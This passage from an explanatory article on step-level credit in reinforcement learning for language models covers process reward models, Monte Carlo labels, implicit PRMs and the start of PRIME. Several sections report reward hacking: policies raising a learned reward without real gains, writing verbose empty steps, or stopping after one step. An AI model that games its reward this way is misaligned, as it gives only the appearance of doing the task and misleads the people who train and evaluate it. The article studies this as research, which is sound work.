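# Implicit and generative process rewards for step-level credit in training language models

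## What is step-level credit, and why did process reward models lose favour in training?

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a problem, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. On mathematics and programming problems, the score usually depends only on the final answer. A process reward also scores the individual steps of the solution, so that training can reinforce good steps and discourage bad ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model trained without process rewards and explained why in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Two later designs, implicit process rewards and generative verifiers, aim to keep the step scores while fixing the faults DeepSeek described.

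### Training on final answers

The language model under training is the policy. It writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each complete solution sampled from it is a rollout. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) applies the standard reinforcement learning terms to language models. The state is the problem plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes only at the end. This single score for the whole solution is the outcome reward. It comes from an outcome verifier, which is either a rule that compares the final answer with a known one or a program that runs code against tests.

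A raw reward does not yet fix the size of the update. If the policy already solves a problem nine times in ten, one more success carries little news. Training algorithms therefore work with an advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than a baseline. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes the baseline from other attempts at the same problem. It samples $G$ rollouts (16 in DeepSeek's case), collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes for each one

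$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the tokens of rollout $i$ more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and the magnitude sets the strength of the push. Each rollout has one $A_i$, so all its tokens get the same push.

Suppose a shopper buys four pens at 3 euros and six notebooks at 5 euros, and pays with a 50-euro note. How much change is due? One rollout runs:

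1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12.
2. Six notebooks cost 6 × 5 = 30.
3. Together that makes 12 + 30 = 32.
4. The change is 50 − 32 = 18.

The sum in step 3 should be 42 and the change 8, so the outcome verifier returns 0. If three other rollouts got the answer right, the mean reward is 0.75, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the failed rollout has an advantage of about −1.73. All four steps get this same penalty, including the two correct multiplications and the last step, which subtracts correctly but uses the wrong total. Step-level credit means giving each step its own share of the success or failure, which here would put most of the penalty on step 3.

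This problem is smaller over many rollouts than it looks in one. The three successful rollouts probably contain steps much like 1 and 2, which earn about +0.58 each time. Because the four advantages sum to zero, training has roughly no net effect on wording that all four rollouts share and mainly changes the wording where they differ. Outcome rewards therefore do assign credit to steps, but only statistically, by comparing many samples. The comparison gets noisier as solutions grow longer and share less text. Zhang puts typical lengths at around 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics, and describes the uniform advantage as a crude approximation that still works for shorter solutions. It may work for longer ones too. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards alone, without step-level credit, using rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens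 and later 65,536, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Outcome rewards can also reinforce bad steps that happen to precede a right answer. The best measurement of this comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 step-by-step solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as correct. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% on the two olympiad-level sets. Stronger models may well do better, but the share rose with difficulty for every model in the sample.

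In the benchmark, a verifier has the same task as the annotators, which is to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is the F1, here the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a verifier scores badly if it flags every solution or accepts every solution.

### Where the step scores come from

A process reward model (PRM) is a model that scores each step of a solution. The older kind is a classifier. Its builders take a language model, show it solutions whose steps carry labels, and train it to predict the label at the end of each step. It outputs a number and writes no reasoning, and the usual name for it is a discriminative PRM. With labels $y_k$ of 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and predicted probabilities $p_k$, the training loss over the $K$ steps of a solution is ordinary cross-entropy:

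$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[\, y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k) \,\right].$$

Once trained, the model can score every step of a solution in a single pass. The hard part is getting the $y_k$.

One way to get step labels is to pay people to write them. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had human labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered ambiguous cases, such as a poor suggestion that is technically still valid. The team supervised the process reward model (PRM) only up to the first wrong step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Because labelling was expensive, the team prioritised solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation,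 with a large PRM in place of the human labellers, this selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random.

Best-of-N selection, which means sampling N solutions and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest, solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems with a PRM built from GPT-4 on these labels. The PRM beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model, a learned classifier that scores only whole solutions, and its lead grew with N. Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy against the PRM, and explicitly left reinforcement learning as a next step. Their result is strong evidence that a PRM can choose well among solutions from a fixed model, but it does not show what happens when a model trains on the scores.

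The other source of labels needs no human judgement of steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cut a solution off after a given step and had a second model, the completer, finish it several times from there. They then counted how many of the endings reached the known answer $a^*$. With $N$ completions ending in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, a step gets either a soft label, the fraction that are right, or a hard label, which is 1 if any of them is right:

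$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = 1 \text{ if some } a_j = a^*, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

These are Monte Carlo step labels. The team used a 7-billion-parameter completer with $N = 8$ to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, and hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer with $N = 4$ matched 86% of those hand labels.

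When Wang and colleagues trained policies against their PRM, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Most of that gain did not depend on step scores, since the same algorithm with a learned outcome reward model reached 81.8% and 31.3%, about two points lower on each benchmark. Both runs used learned reward models rather than an outcome verifier, so the results cannot show that a PRM improves on simply checking the answer, which later became the important comparison.

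### Two meanings of a good step

Human labels and Monte Carlo labels measure different things. Lightman's labellers mainly judged whether a step was correct and reasonable. A Monte Carlo label estimates whether the solution is likely to succeed after that step. In reinforcement learning terms, it estimates the step's Q value, the outcome expected after taking it.

The example of the shopper's change shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a completer finishes the solution eight times after each step, and the invented counts below show how many attempts succeed.

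| Step | Valid? | Completions with the right answer | Hard label | Advantage from the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 3 = 12 | yes | 7 of 8 | good | −1.73 |
| 2. 6 × 5 = 30 | yes | 7 of 8 | good | −1.73 |
| 3. 12 + 30 = 32 | no | 1 of 8 | good | −1.73 |
| 4. 50 − 32 = 18 | yes, given step 3 | 0 of 8 | bad | −1.73 |

After step 3, one completion rechecked the addition and recovered, so the hard label is good. After step 4 none recovered, so the label is bad, although the subtraction itself is correct. The hard labels are therefore wrong for both steps. Soft labels do better, since the fall from 7 in 8 to 1 in 8 points to step 3. More completions would not help the hard label. If each completion has a one-in-ten chance of recovering from a wrong step, at least one of four recovers in 34% of cases, and at least one of eight in 57%. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy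 of hard labels declined as $N$ rose above 4, which they attributed to false positives.

Valid steps can also lower the chance of success. A model asked to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 might add them one by one, starting with "1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6". Each line is correct, but a model that makes one mistake in every fifty additions will probably get the total wrong, whereas pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on would take only two lines. A labeller checking for validity would accept the first approach, but a Monte Carlo label would give it a lower score.

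Annotation rules do not always separate a step's correctness from its effect on reaching the solution. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a rule from Uesato and colleagues (2022) that counts a step as a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect, or if the correct solution can no longer be reached without revising that step. The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) instead accept a step that heads in the wrong direction, provided it is a logical thing to try.

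The chance of success seems the more natural quantity for training, because reinforcement learning defines an action's advantage by how much the action changes the expected outcome. But the chance of success depends on which model completes the solution. A stronger model may succeed from a step where a weaker one always fails, so the labels become outdated as the policy improves. A step's validity does not depend on the model, but a valid step may make no progress towards the solution. ProcessBench measures validity, so a PRM that estimates the chance of success very well could still do poorly on it.

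### DeepSeek's reasons

*DeepSeek-R1* discusses process rewards in one paragraph of an appendix on unsuccessful attempts, where it names three limitations. First, it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, because labels from models may be unsatisfactory and labels from people do not scale. Third, once a model-based PRM enters training, "it inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task, and retraining the reward model takes further resources and complicates the pipeline.

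The paragraph gives no training curves or scores, and readers cannot tell how large the PRM was, what labels it had or how soon the hacking set in. DeepSeek also cautioned at the start of the appendix that its failures do not show that these approaches cannot produce good reasoning models. The account deserves weight because the team has unusual experience of training at scale (some Math-Shepherd authors, including Peiyi Wang, also worked on R1), but it is not a controlled comparison.

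Other work supports the first two complaints. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, they found that line breaks, which usually mark steps, split some solutions into fragments and left others as long paragraphs, so they had a large language model re-segment every solution before annotation. Their expert annotators struggled to judge steps even with reference solutions. On the harder olympiad set, the first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the flawed solutions, and the team discarded about 30% of all solutions because annotators did not agree. *PRO-Step* (2026) is a recent example from outside mathematics, which trains a PRM for models that search for documents before answering. In an audit of its labels, agreement on final answers was high, with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Kappa was 0.12 on intermediate reasoning steps, although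 those steps were only a tenth of the audit and the judges were asked a vague question, whether a step adds useful new information.

Automatic labels have since improved. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites later work in which a language model acting as judge produced better PRM training data than Monte Carlo completion did. Better labels don't prevent reward hacking, however, which is a problem for any learned reward. For this reason, DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models, whether outcome or process, on its reasoning tasks. It did use preference-based reward models for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to hacking. Outcome verifiers had largely removed the need for a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026)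 argues that a PRM is itself a learned verifier, so using one makes the reward gameable again, now at the level of steps.

### What happens when a policy optimises a fixed reward model

DeepSeek cites an experiment from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) for its claim about reward hacking. Measuring this effect with people would require them to keep judging the policy's output throughout training. The researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimised a policy against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

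The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose with it for a while, reached a peak and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one (a measure of how far training has moved the policy's output distribution), they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The same formula returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, about 2.7 times as far out, where the policy would be no better than when it started. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, and worked much like stopping early.

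A reward model is accurate on text like its training data. Optimisation moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which increasingly includes text that the reward model scores too high by mistake. If the reward model is frozen, these mistakes remain. Retraining it on fresh rollouts would correct some of them, but a discriminative PRM needs new step labels for those rollouts, so reducing reward hacking this way means paying for labelling again.

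Gao's experiment used preferences between whole responses and no process rewards, so it doesn't fully support "inevitably", though that seems a fair guess. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that optimise preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Step scores can also be exploited in other ways, because the policy decides how many steps to write. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates PRMs as more open to hacking than outcome rewards, typically through verbose and empty intermediate steps, and in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) one policy ended up writing a single step and stopping. Math-Shepherd had an early sign of a related problem, in which a PRM becomes less useful as the policy improves. Before reinforcement learning, picking solutions by PRM score beat majority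 voting on 500 MATH problems, by 37.3% to 35.1%. Afterwards, with the same PRM and the improved policy, it lost by 41.1% to 42.3%, though it stayed ahead on GSM8K.

### What survived

PRMs lost favour only for training. In the same paragraph that rejects them for that use, DeepSeek says they are good at reranking a model's best responses and guiding a search. It concludes only that their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation they required. People still build discriminative PRMs for ranking. For instance, *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a step classifier on symbolic reasoning chains and uses it to choose the best of eight solutions, scoring each solution by its weakest step.

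A flawed PRM does less harm when ranking solutions than in training, because ranking leaves the policy unchanged and the number of candidates, $n$, limits the optimisation pressure. Choosing the best of $n$ samples shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.2 for eight samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, and best-of-$n$ can also over-optimise. In Math-Shepherd, accuracy with 7-billion-parameter reward models fell as the number of candidates grew. But $n$ can be kept small in ranking, and a bad choice affects only one answer, whereas a bad reward in training changes the policy that generates the next batch.

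A newer step reward has to be more efficient and harder to exploit. Its efficiency depends on how many labels it needs before training, how much computation it adds during training, and whether it improves the policy more than using the same resources for extra rollouts with a plain outcome reward. Exploitation is a risk because the policy trains against the step scores for hundreds or thousands of updates. The test is whether the policy's accuracy under an outcome verifier keeps rising for as long as the step scores do.

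## How can a model trained only on final answers score each step?

An outcome verifier can label whole solutions with little effort, whereas step labels require human annotators or many extra completions. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) obtain step scores from these solution labels alone. They train an outcome reward model on right and wrong solutions, but compute its reward by comparing the probabilities that two language models give to the solution, which makes it an implicit process reward model (PRM).

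A standard reward model's scores are of little use before the last token. Its reward head, a small output layer, turns the network's internal state into a score, but training corrects that score only at the end of the text. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven such models on pairs of chat responses and read their scores halfway through each response. The better response had the higher halfway score in 48% to 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

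### A reward built from two probabilities

Start with two copies of the same language model. One stays frozen and serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training changes the other, $\pi_\theta$. For a solution $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the reward is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})},$$

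where $y_{<i}$ stands for the problem and the tokens before token $i$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant (0.05 in Yuan's experiments). The two forms are equal because a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. A positive reward means that training has made the solution more probable.

The labels cover only whole solutions. With $l = 1$ for a right answer and $l = 0$ for a wrong one, the cross-entropy loss is

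$$-\left[\, l \log \sigma(r(y)) + (1-l) \log\left(1 - \sigma(r(y))\right) \right],$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Another option is direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on preferences. It takes a right solution $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$ to the same problem and minimises $-\log \sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$.

The reward is a sum over tokens, so it can be split at any point. If $q_t$ is the sum up to the end of step $t$, the reward for that step is $q_t - q_{t-1}$, the sum over the step's own tokens. In the shopper's wrong addition, 12 + 30 = 32, suppose the reference model gives the token "32" a probability of 0.10 and the trained model gives it 0.02. With $\beta = 0.05$, that token contributes $0.05 \times \log 0.2 \approx -0.08$ to the reward for step 3. Scoring a solution takes one pass through each network. Yuan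 and colleagues report that their version of Math-Shepherd used 38.8 times as much computation for labelling and training.

### Why a prefix score is an average over endings

Anyone can split a total into parts, so the split alone doesn't show that the parts measure anything. Yuan's main theoretical result is that the prefix sum equals a kind of average of the final reward, taken over every ending that the reference model could write from that point:

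$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})} \left[ e^{r(y)/\beta} \right].$$

The proof is short. Let $z$ be a possible ending. By definition, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole solution, and this factors into a ratio for the prefix and a ratio for the ending. The expectation is therefore

$$\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t}) \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}.$$

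The reference model's probabilities for the ending cancel, and the trained model's probabilities for all endings sum to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $q_t$.

The formula for $q_t$ exponentiates the rewards before averaging them, which gives high rewards extra weight, so $q_t$ is what is usually called a soft Q value. Yuan and colleagues describe it as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, and so as the Q value, which is a little loose because a Q value in the usual sense is a plain average. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, had already shown that DPO training makes a language model's raw outputs a soft Q function. Yuan's version covers any loss that uses the log-ratio reward, including cross-entropy, which does not need pairs.

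### How $\beta$ moves the blame

The constant $\beta$ controls how much extra weight high rewards get. A small example, which is not from Yuan's paper, shows how much this matters. In it, the reference model begins a solution with step A or step B equally often. Solutions that begin with A reach the right answer 90% of the time, and those that begin with B reach it 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 50%, so A's ordinary advantage is +0.4 and B's is −0.4.

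Let the target reward $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-ratio reward cannot take exactly these values, because $\pi_\theta$ must still assign probabilities that sum to 1. It can match them only after subtracting a constant:

$$r(y) = R(y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{R/\beta}\right].$$

With $\beta = 1$, the constant is $\log\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 0.62$. The score after A is $\log(0.9e + 0.1) - 0.62 \approx 0.31$, and after B it is $\log(0.1e + 0.9) - 0.62 \approx -0.46$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the scores are 0.03 and −0.08. The table shows both steps of every possible solution.

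| Solution | Share of rollouts | First step, $\beta = 1$ | Last step, $\beta = 1$ | First step, $\beta = 0.05$ | Last step, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right answer | 45% | +0.31 | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| A, wrong answer | 5% | +0.31 | −0.93 | +0.03 | −0.99 |
| B, right answer | 5% | −0.46 | +0.84 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| B, wrong answer | 45% | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.88 |

When a solution begins with B and fails, B gets about three quarters of the blame at $\beta = 1$ but only 8% at $\beta = 0.05$. At $\beta = 0.05$, a right ending is weighted $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as heavily as a wrong one. Cutting the chance of success tenfold then lowers the score by only $0.05 \times \log 10 \approx 0.12$, while losing the last chance of success removes nearly all of the remaining score. B leaves a one-in-ten chance, so most of the penalty falls on the final wrong step.

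In the shopper's example, a small $\beta$ puts most of the blame on the wrong step, as the hard Monte Carlo label does. If the completion counts (7, 1 and 0 of 8 after steps 2, 3 and 4) give the true chances of success, then at $\beta = 0.05$ the faulty addition in step 3 gets −0.10 and the valid subtraction in step 4 gets −0.90. At $\beta = 1$, step 3 gets −0.72 and step 4 gets −0.19.

These figures assume that training opens a gap of 1 between the rewards for right and wrong answers. After training, $\beta$ is only a multiplier, and how the blame is split depends on how far apart the likelihood ratios of right and wrong answers have moved. A gap of 1 at $\beta = 0.05$ means a factor of $e^{20}$. A wrong solution of 300 tokens falls that far if training makes each token about 6% less probable on average. With a smaller gap, the penalty would be less concentrated on the last step. Yuan and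 colleagues chose 0.05 by experiment, and the value that best ranks whole solutions may not be the best one for dividing the blame.

They also prove that $q_t$ lies between the plain average of $r$ over the possible endings and the maximum of $r$. It approaches the average as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. They match the average to soft Monte Carlo labels and the maximum to hard ones. They argue that soft labels are too low because a weak completer misses solutions it should find, and that hard labels are too high because one lucky completion is enough to mark a step correct. A score between the two could therefore be more accurate than either.

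This argument is weak. For a given completer, the Q value is by definition the plain average of the verifier's results, and a soft label is a noisy but unbiased estimate of it. In the example above, B's true chance of success is 0.1. At $\beta = 0.05$, the formula gives B a score of 0.88 before subtracting the constant. That score is between 0.1 and 1, but far from 0.1. Soft labels run too low only if they are meant to measure something other than the completer's own chance of success, such as the validity of the step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that Monte Carlo labels match human annotations poorly whatever the number of completions or the strength of the completer. If soft and hard labels are both poor estimates of validity, a score between them may well be poor too. Yuan and colleagues do cite concurrent work that supports an intermediate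 score better than the bounds do. In that work, a step reward of this exponential kind beat both soft and hard labels in best-of-N selection.

### The learned reward and real success

A larger problem is that both the bounds and the identity for $q_t$ concern the model's own reward $r$. The proof doesn't use the labels, so the identity holds whether $\pi_\theta$ learned from correct labels, random labels, or unrelated text. Before any training, every reward is zero and the identity reduces to 0 = 0. Rafailov and colleagues show more generally that any language model is the optimal soft Q function for some reward, though that reward may not be well behaved.

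Step-level credit requires the real chance of success from a given prefix. $q_t$ can track that chance only if the learned reward is accurate on the endings that the reference model might write from that prefix, and the training data contain almost none of them. In long solutions, nearly every prefix beyond the first few steps occurs only once in the data, with a single ending. Many ways of dividing the reward among the tokens therefore fit the labels equally well, which is why Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the credit for individual tokens "weakly identified" in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*.

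The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows where the credit comes from. Its derivative with respect to the log-probability of token $i$ is

$$\beta\left(\sigma(r(y)) - l\right),$$

which does not depend on $i$. So a wrong solution pushes down the log-probabilities of all its tokens equally, just as a GRPO update does. The implicit PRM therefore learns credit only statistically, as outcome-reward training does, but it stores the result in a separate network that can score a new rollout step by step.

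Evidence suggests that this works to some degree. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and planted two errors in it, an inflated salary and a management position. The token rewards identified both errors. This was a qualitative illustration, and the researchers called for a larger study.

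Nikulkov's broader measurements compare implicit models trained with DPO to models with an ordinary reward head trained on the same chat data. Given only the first half of each response, the implicit models picked the better of two responses in 74% to 80% of pairs, and the ordinary models did so in 48% to 60%. On complete responses, the implicit models did worse at every size, by six to eleven points. Nikulkov also trained reward-head models to predict their own final score from every prefix. At the halfway point, these did worse than the implicit models on the two smallest networks but better on the largest, by 88.9% to 78.3%. Implicit prefix scores therefore carry information about the outcome, though direct training on prefixes can extract more of it. The data were chat preferences, so the percentages may not carry over to mathematics.

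Prefix scores are sums over many tokens, and the differences between neighbouring prefixes are much noisier. Gao, Chen and colleagues trained an improved implicit model to predict the outcome from every prefix. They then cut solutions to MATH problems at random points, took the five most probable next tokens at each cut, and completed the solution once from each, giving 2,500 branches. The prefix score predicted correctness moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the change in score from the added token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the result. A low correlation was expected, because one completion is a noisy measure and one token rarely decides a solution. Rewards for whole steps should be more predictive, but this result is a reason not to read much into the reward of any single token.

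Log-ratio rewards may also depend more on a response's wording than on its meaning. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained log-ratio models and reward heads from the same six starting models, with the same data and loss. The log-ratio models ranked whole responses less accurately on familiar data and on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on the new subjects of mathematics and code. The researchers' theoretical explanation is that a reward head works from the network's internal representation of the text, while a log-ratio depends more on the particular tokens, so raising one response's log-ratio reward can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. They did not test individual steps, but if the finding extends to them, an implicit PRM could score the same valid step differently depending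 on its wording.

### A ceiling on right answers

Applied to an empty prefix, where $q_0 = 0$, the identity gives $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}] = 1$. This is just the requirement that the trained model's probabilities sum to 1, but it limits the reward that right answers can earn. Let $p$ be the reference model's pass rate on a problem. Right answers contribute $p \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{right}]$ to a total of 1, so that average is at most $1/p$. The exponential of a mean never exceeds the mean of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality), and therefore

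$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\, r \mid \text{right} \,\right] \le \beta \log \frac{1}{p}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ and a pass rate of 45%, an average right answer can score at most 0.04. The sigmoid in the cross-entropy loss turns that into a probability of 0.51, barely better than even, however long training lasts. At a pass rate of 10%, the ceiling rises to 0.115, which the sigmoid turns into 0.53. This limit applies to the average over everything the reference model might write, so a model that memorises particular training solutions can still score those far higher.

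The reward for a wrong answer has no corresponding lower bound. Rafailov and colleagues derived a related result, that the average log-ratio reward over the reference model's own samples equals $-\beta$ times a KL divergence and so cannot be positive. Training therefore has to separate right answers from wrong ones mainly by lowering the rewards of wrong answers. The sigmoid of the reward is not a calibrated probability of correctness, and scores are not comparable between easy and hard problems, because the rewards of right answers to hard problems have more room to rise.

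The model can still rank solutions to the same problem. Razin and colleagues proved that a log-ratio model can score all right answers above all wrong ones by a fixed margin, even when the total probability of right answers rises by no more than a constant factor. They illustrated this with the task of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. A one-billion-parameter log-ratio model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy but could not produce any valid routes.

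Yuan and colleagues saw something similar when they used their implicit PRMs to solve MATH problems directly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% before reward training, 28.6% after training with cross-entropy, and 25.8% after training with DPO. This is probably because lowering the probability of the sampled wrong solutions moves probability to other text, much of it also wrong. An implicit PRM is still a language model, so it can write solutions, but it may write them poorly even if it scores them well.

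### Tests on choosing among solutions

In December 2024, Yuan and colleagues tested their implicit PRMs with best-of-N selection on 500 MATH problems. The training data consisted of eight solutions to each of 33,000 math problems, sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also the starting point and reference model for the PRMs. They trained PRMs with DPO, cross-entropy, and two other preference losses, NCA and KTO. Three models generated the candidate solutions, with N set to 4, 16 and 64, and each solution's score was its lowest step reward. For comparison, they reimplemented Math-Shepherd on the same training problems and solutions, and ranked candidates by their log-probability under the untrained reference model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

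| Reward model | Mistral-7B, N = 64 | Llama-8B, N = 64 | Llama-70B, N = 64 | Average over all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Math-Shepherd, reimplemented | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Untrained reference model | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |
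| Implicit PRM, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| One sample, no selection | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |

DPO beat the reimplemented Math-Shepherd by 2.6 points on average, without any step labels. But the paper's claim that its implicit PRMs generally outperform the baselines is too strong. Cross-entropy led Math-Shepherd by only 0.6 points, which is small for a test on 500 problems, and KTO did worse than Math-Shepherd. Two public PRMs trained on Monte Carlo step labels averaged 49.1, ahead of cross-entropy, though their training data was different. Cross-entropy and KTO also did worse than plain majority voting until they were combined with it by summing the scores of all solutions that shared an answer. Cross-entropy then became the best of the four losses. It also worked with only one solution per problem, while DPO needs at least one right and one wrong.

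Picking solutions by their log-probability under the untrained reference model already raised average accuracy from 39.1% to 45.8%, about 60% of the improvement that DPO achieved. Reward training helped most on solutions from the weakest model, Mistral-7B, where it added about ten points at N = 64. On solutions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, DPO added about one point and cross-entropy made selection worse. Accuracy with cross-entropy on those solutions also fell from 70.6% to 67.2% as N rose from 4 to 64, a sign of over-optimisation.

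Another test by Yuan and colleagues suggests that the identity does little to explain these results. They trained and used a DPO model with no reference model, and its accuracies in the nine settings average 50.3%, practically the same as with one. They note that the identity still holds in this case if the reference is uniform, giving every token the same probability. But the average is then over random strings of tokens, essentially none of which correctly complete a mathematical solution. Since the score ranks solutions about as well without a reference model, its success probably doesn't come from estimating a Q value.

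In later tests, implicit PRMs also ranked whole solutions reasonably well. Gao, Chen and colleagues retrained one with cross-entropy on four small models and compared it with Q-RM, a reward model that learns explicit token scores from pairs of solutions. Averaged over two mathematics benchmarks, the implicit PRM scored 25.1% against Q-RM's 27.1% on the smallest Qwen model and 46.7% against 47.3% on an 8-billion-parameter one, and it led slightly on two Llama models. Their improved version, trained on every prefix, gained 3.0 points on the smallest model but only 0.1 on the largest. Choosing among finished solutions mostly requires judging each one overall, so a PRM can do it well while giving low scores to the wrong steps.

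Yuan and colleagues also tested whether adding step labels would help. They trained the DPO model further on the Monte Carlo labels from their Math-Shepherd reimplementation, raising the rewards of steps labelled good and lowering those of steps labelled bad. Its average fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. (The paper's table prints these averages as 49.3 and 49.2, which don't match its own rows.) They warned against concluding that step labels are useless, because the Monte Carlo labels were noisy and their training method may not have been the best one. Those labels were also based on whether solutions reach the right answer, the same kind of information the implicit PRM already had. The experiment did not include human labels of validity, which might have added more.

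## How does PRIME train with implicit rewards, and what does it gain?

An implicit PRM learns from outcome labels, and reinforcement learning with an outcome verifier produces new ones in every round. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) therefore train the PRM alongside the policy in PRIME, the method introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. The team, which includes all nine people who developed the implicit PRM, released the paper in February 2025 and revised it that September.

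### One round of training

The main experiment starts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 230,000 step-by-step answers written by a larger Llama model. Three copies of the fine-tuned model serve as the policy, the PRM and the frozen reference model. Because the PRM and the reference model start out identical, every token's reward is initially zero, so the first update depends only on the verifier.

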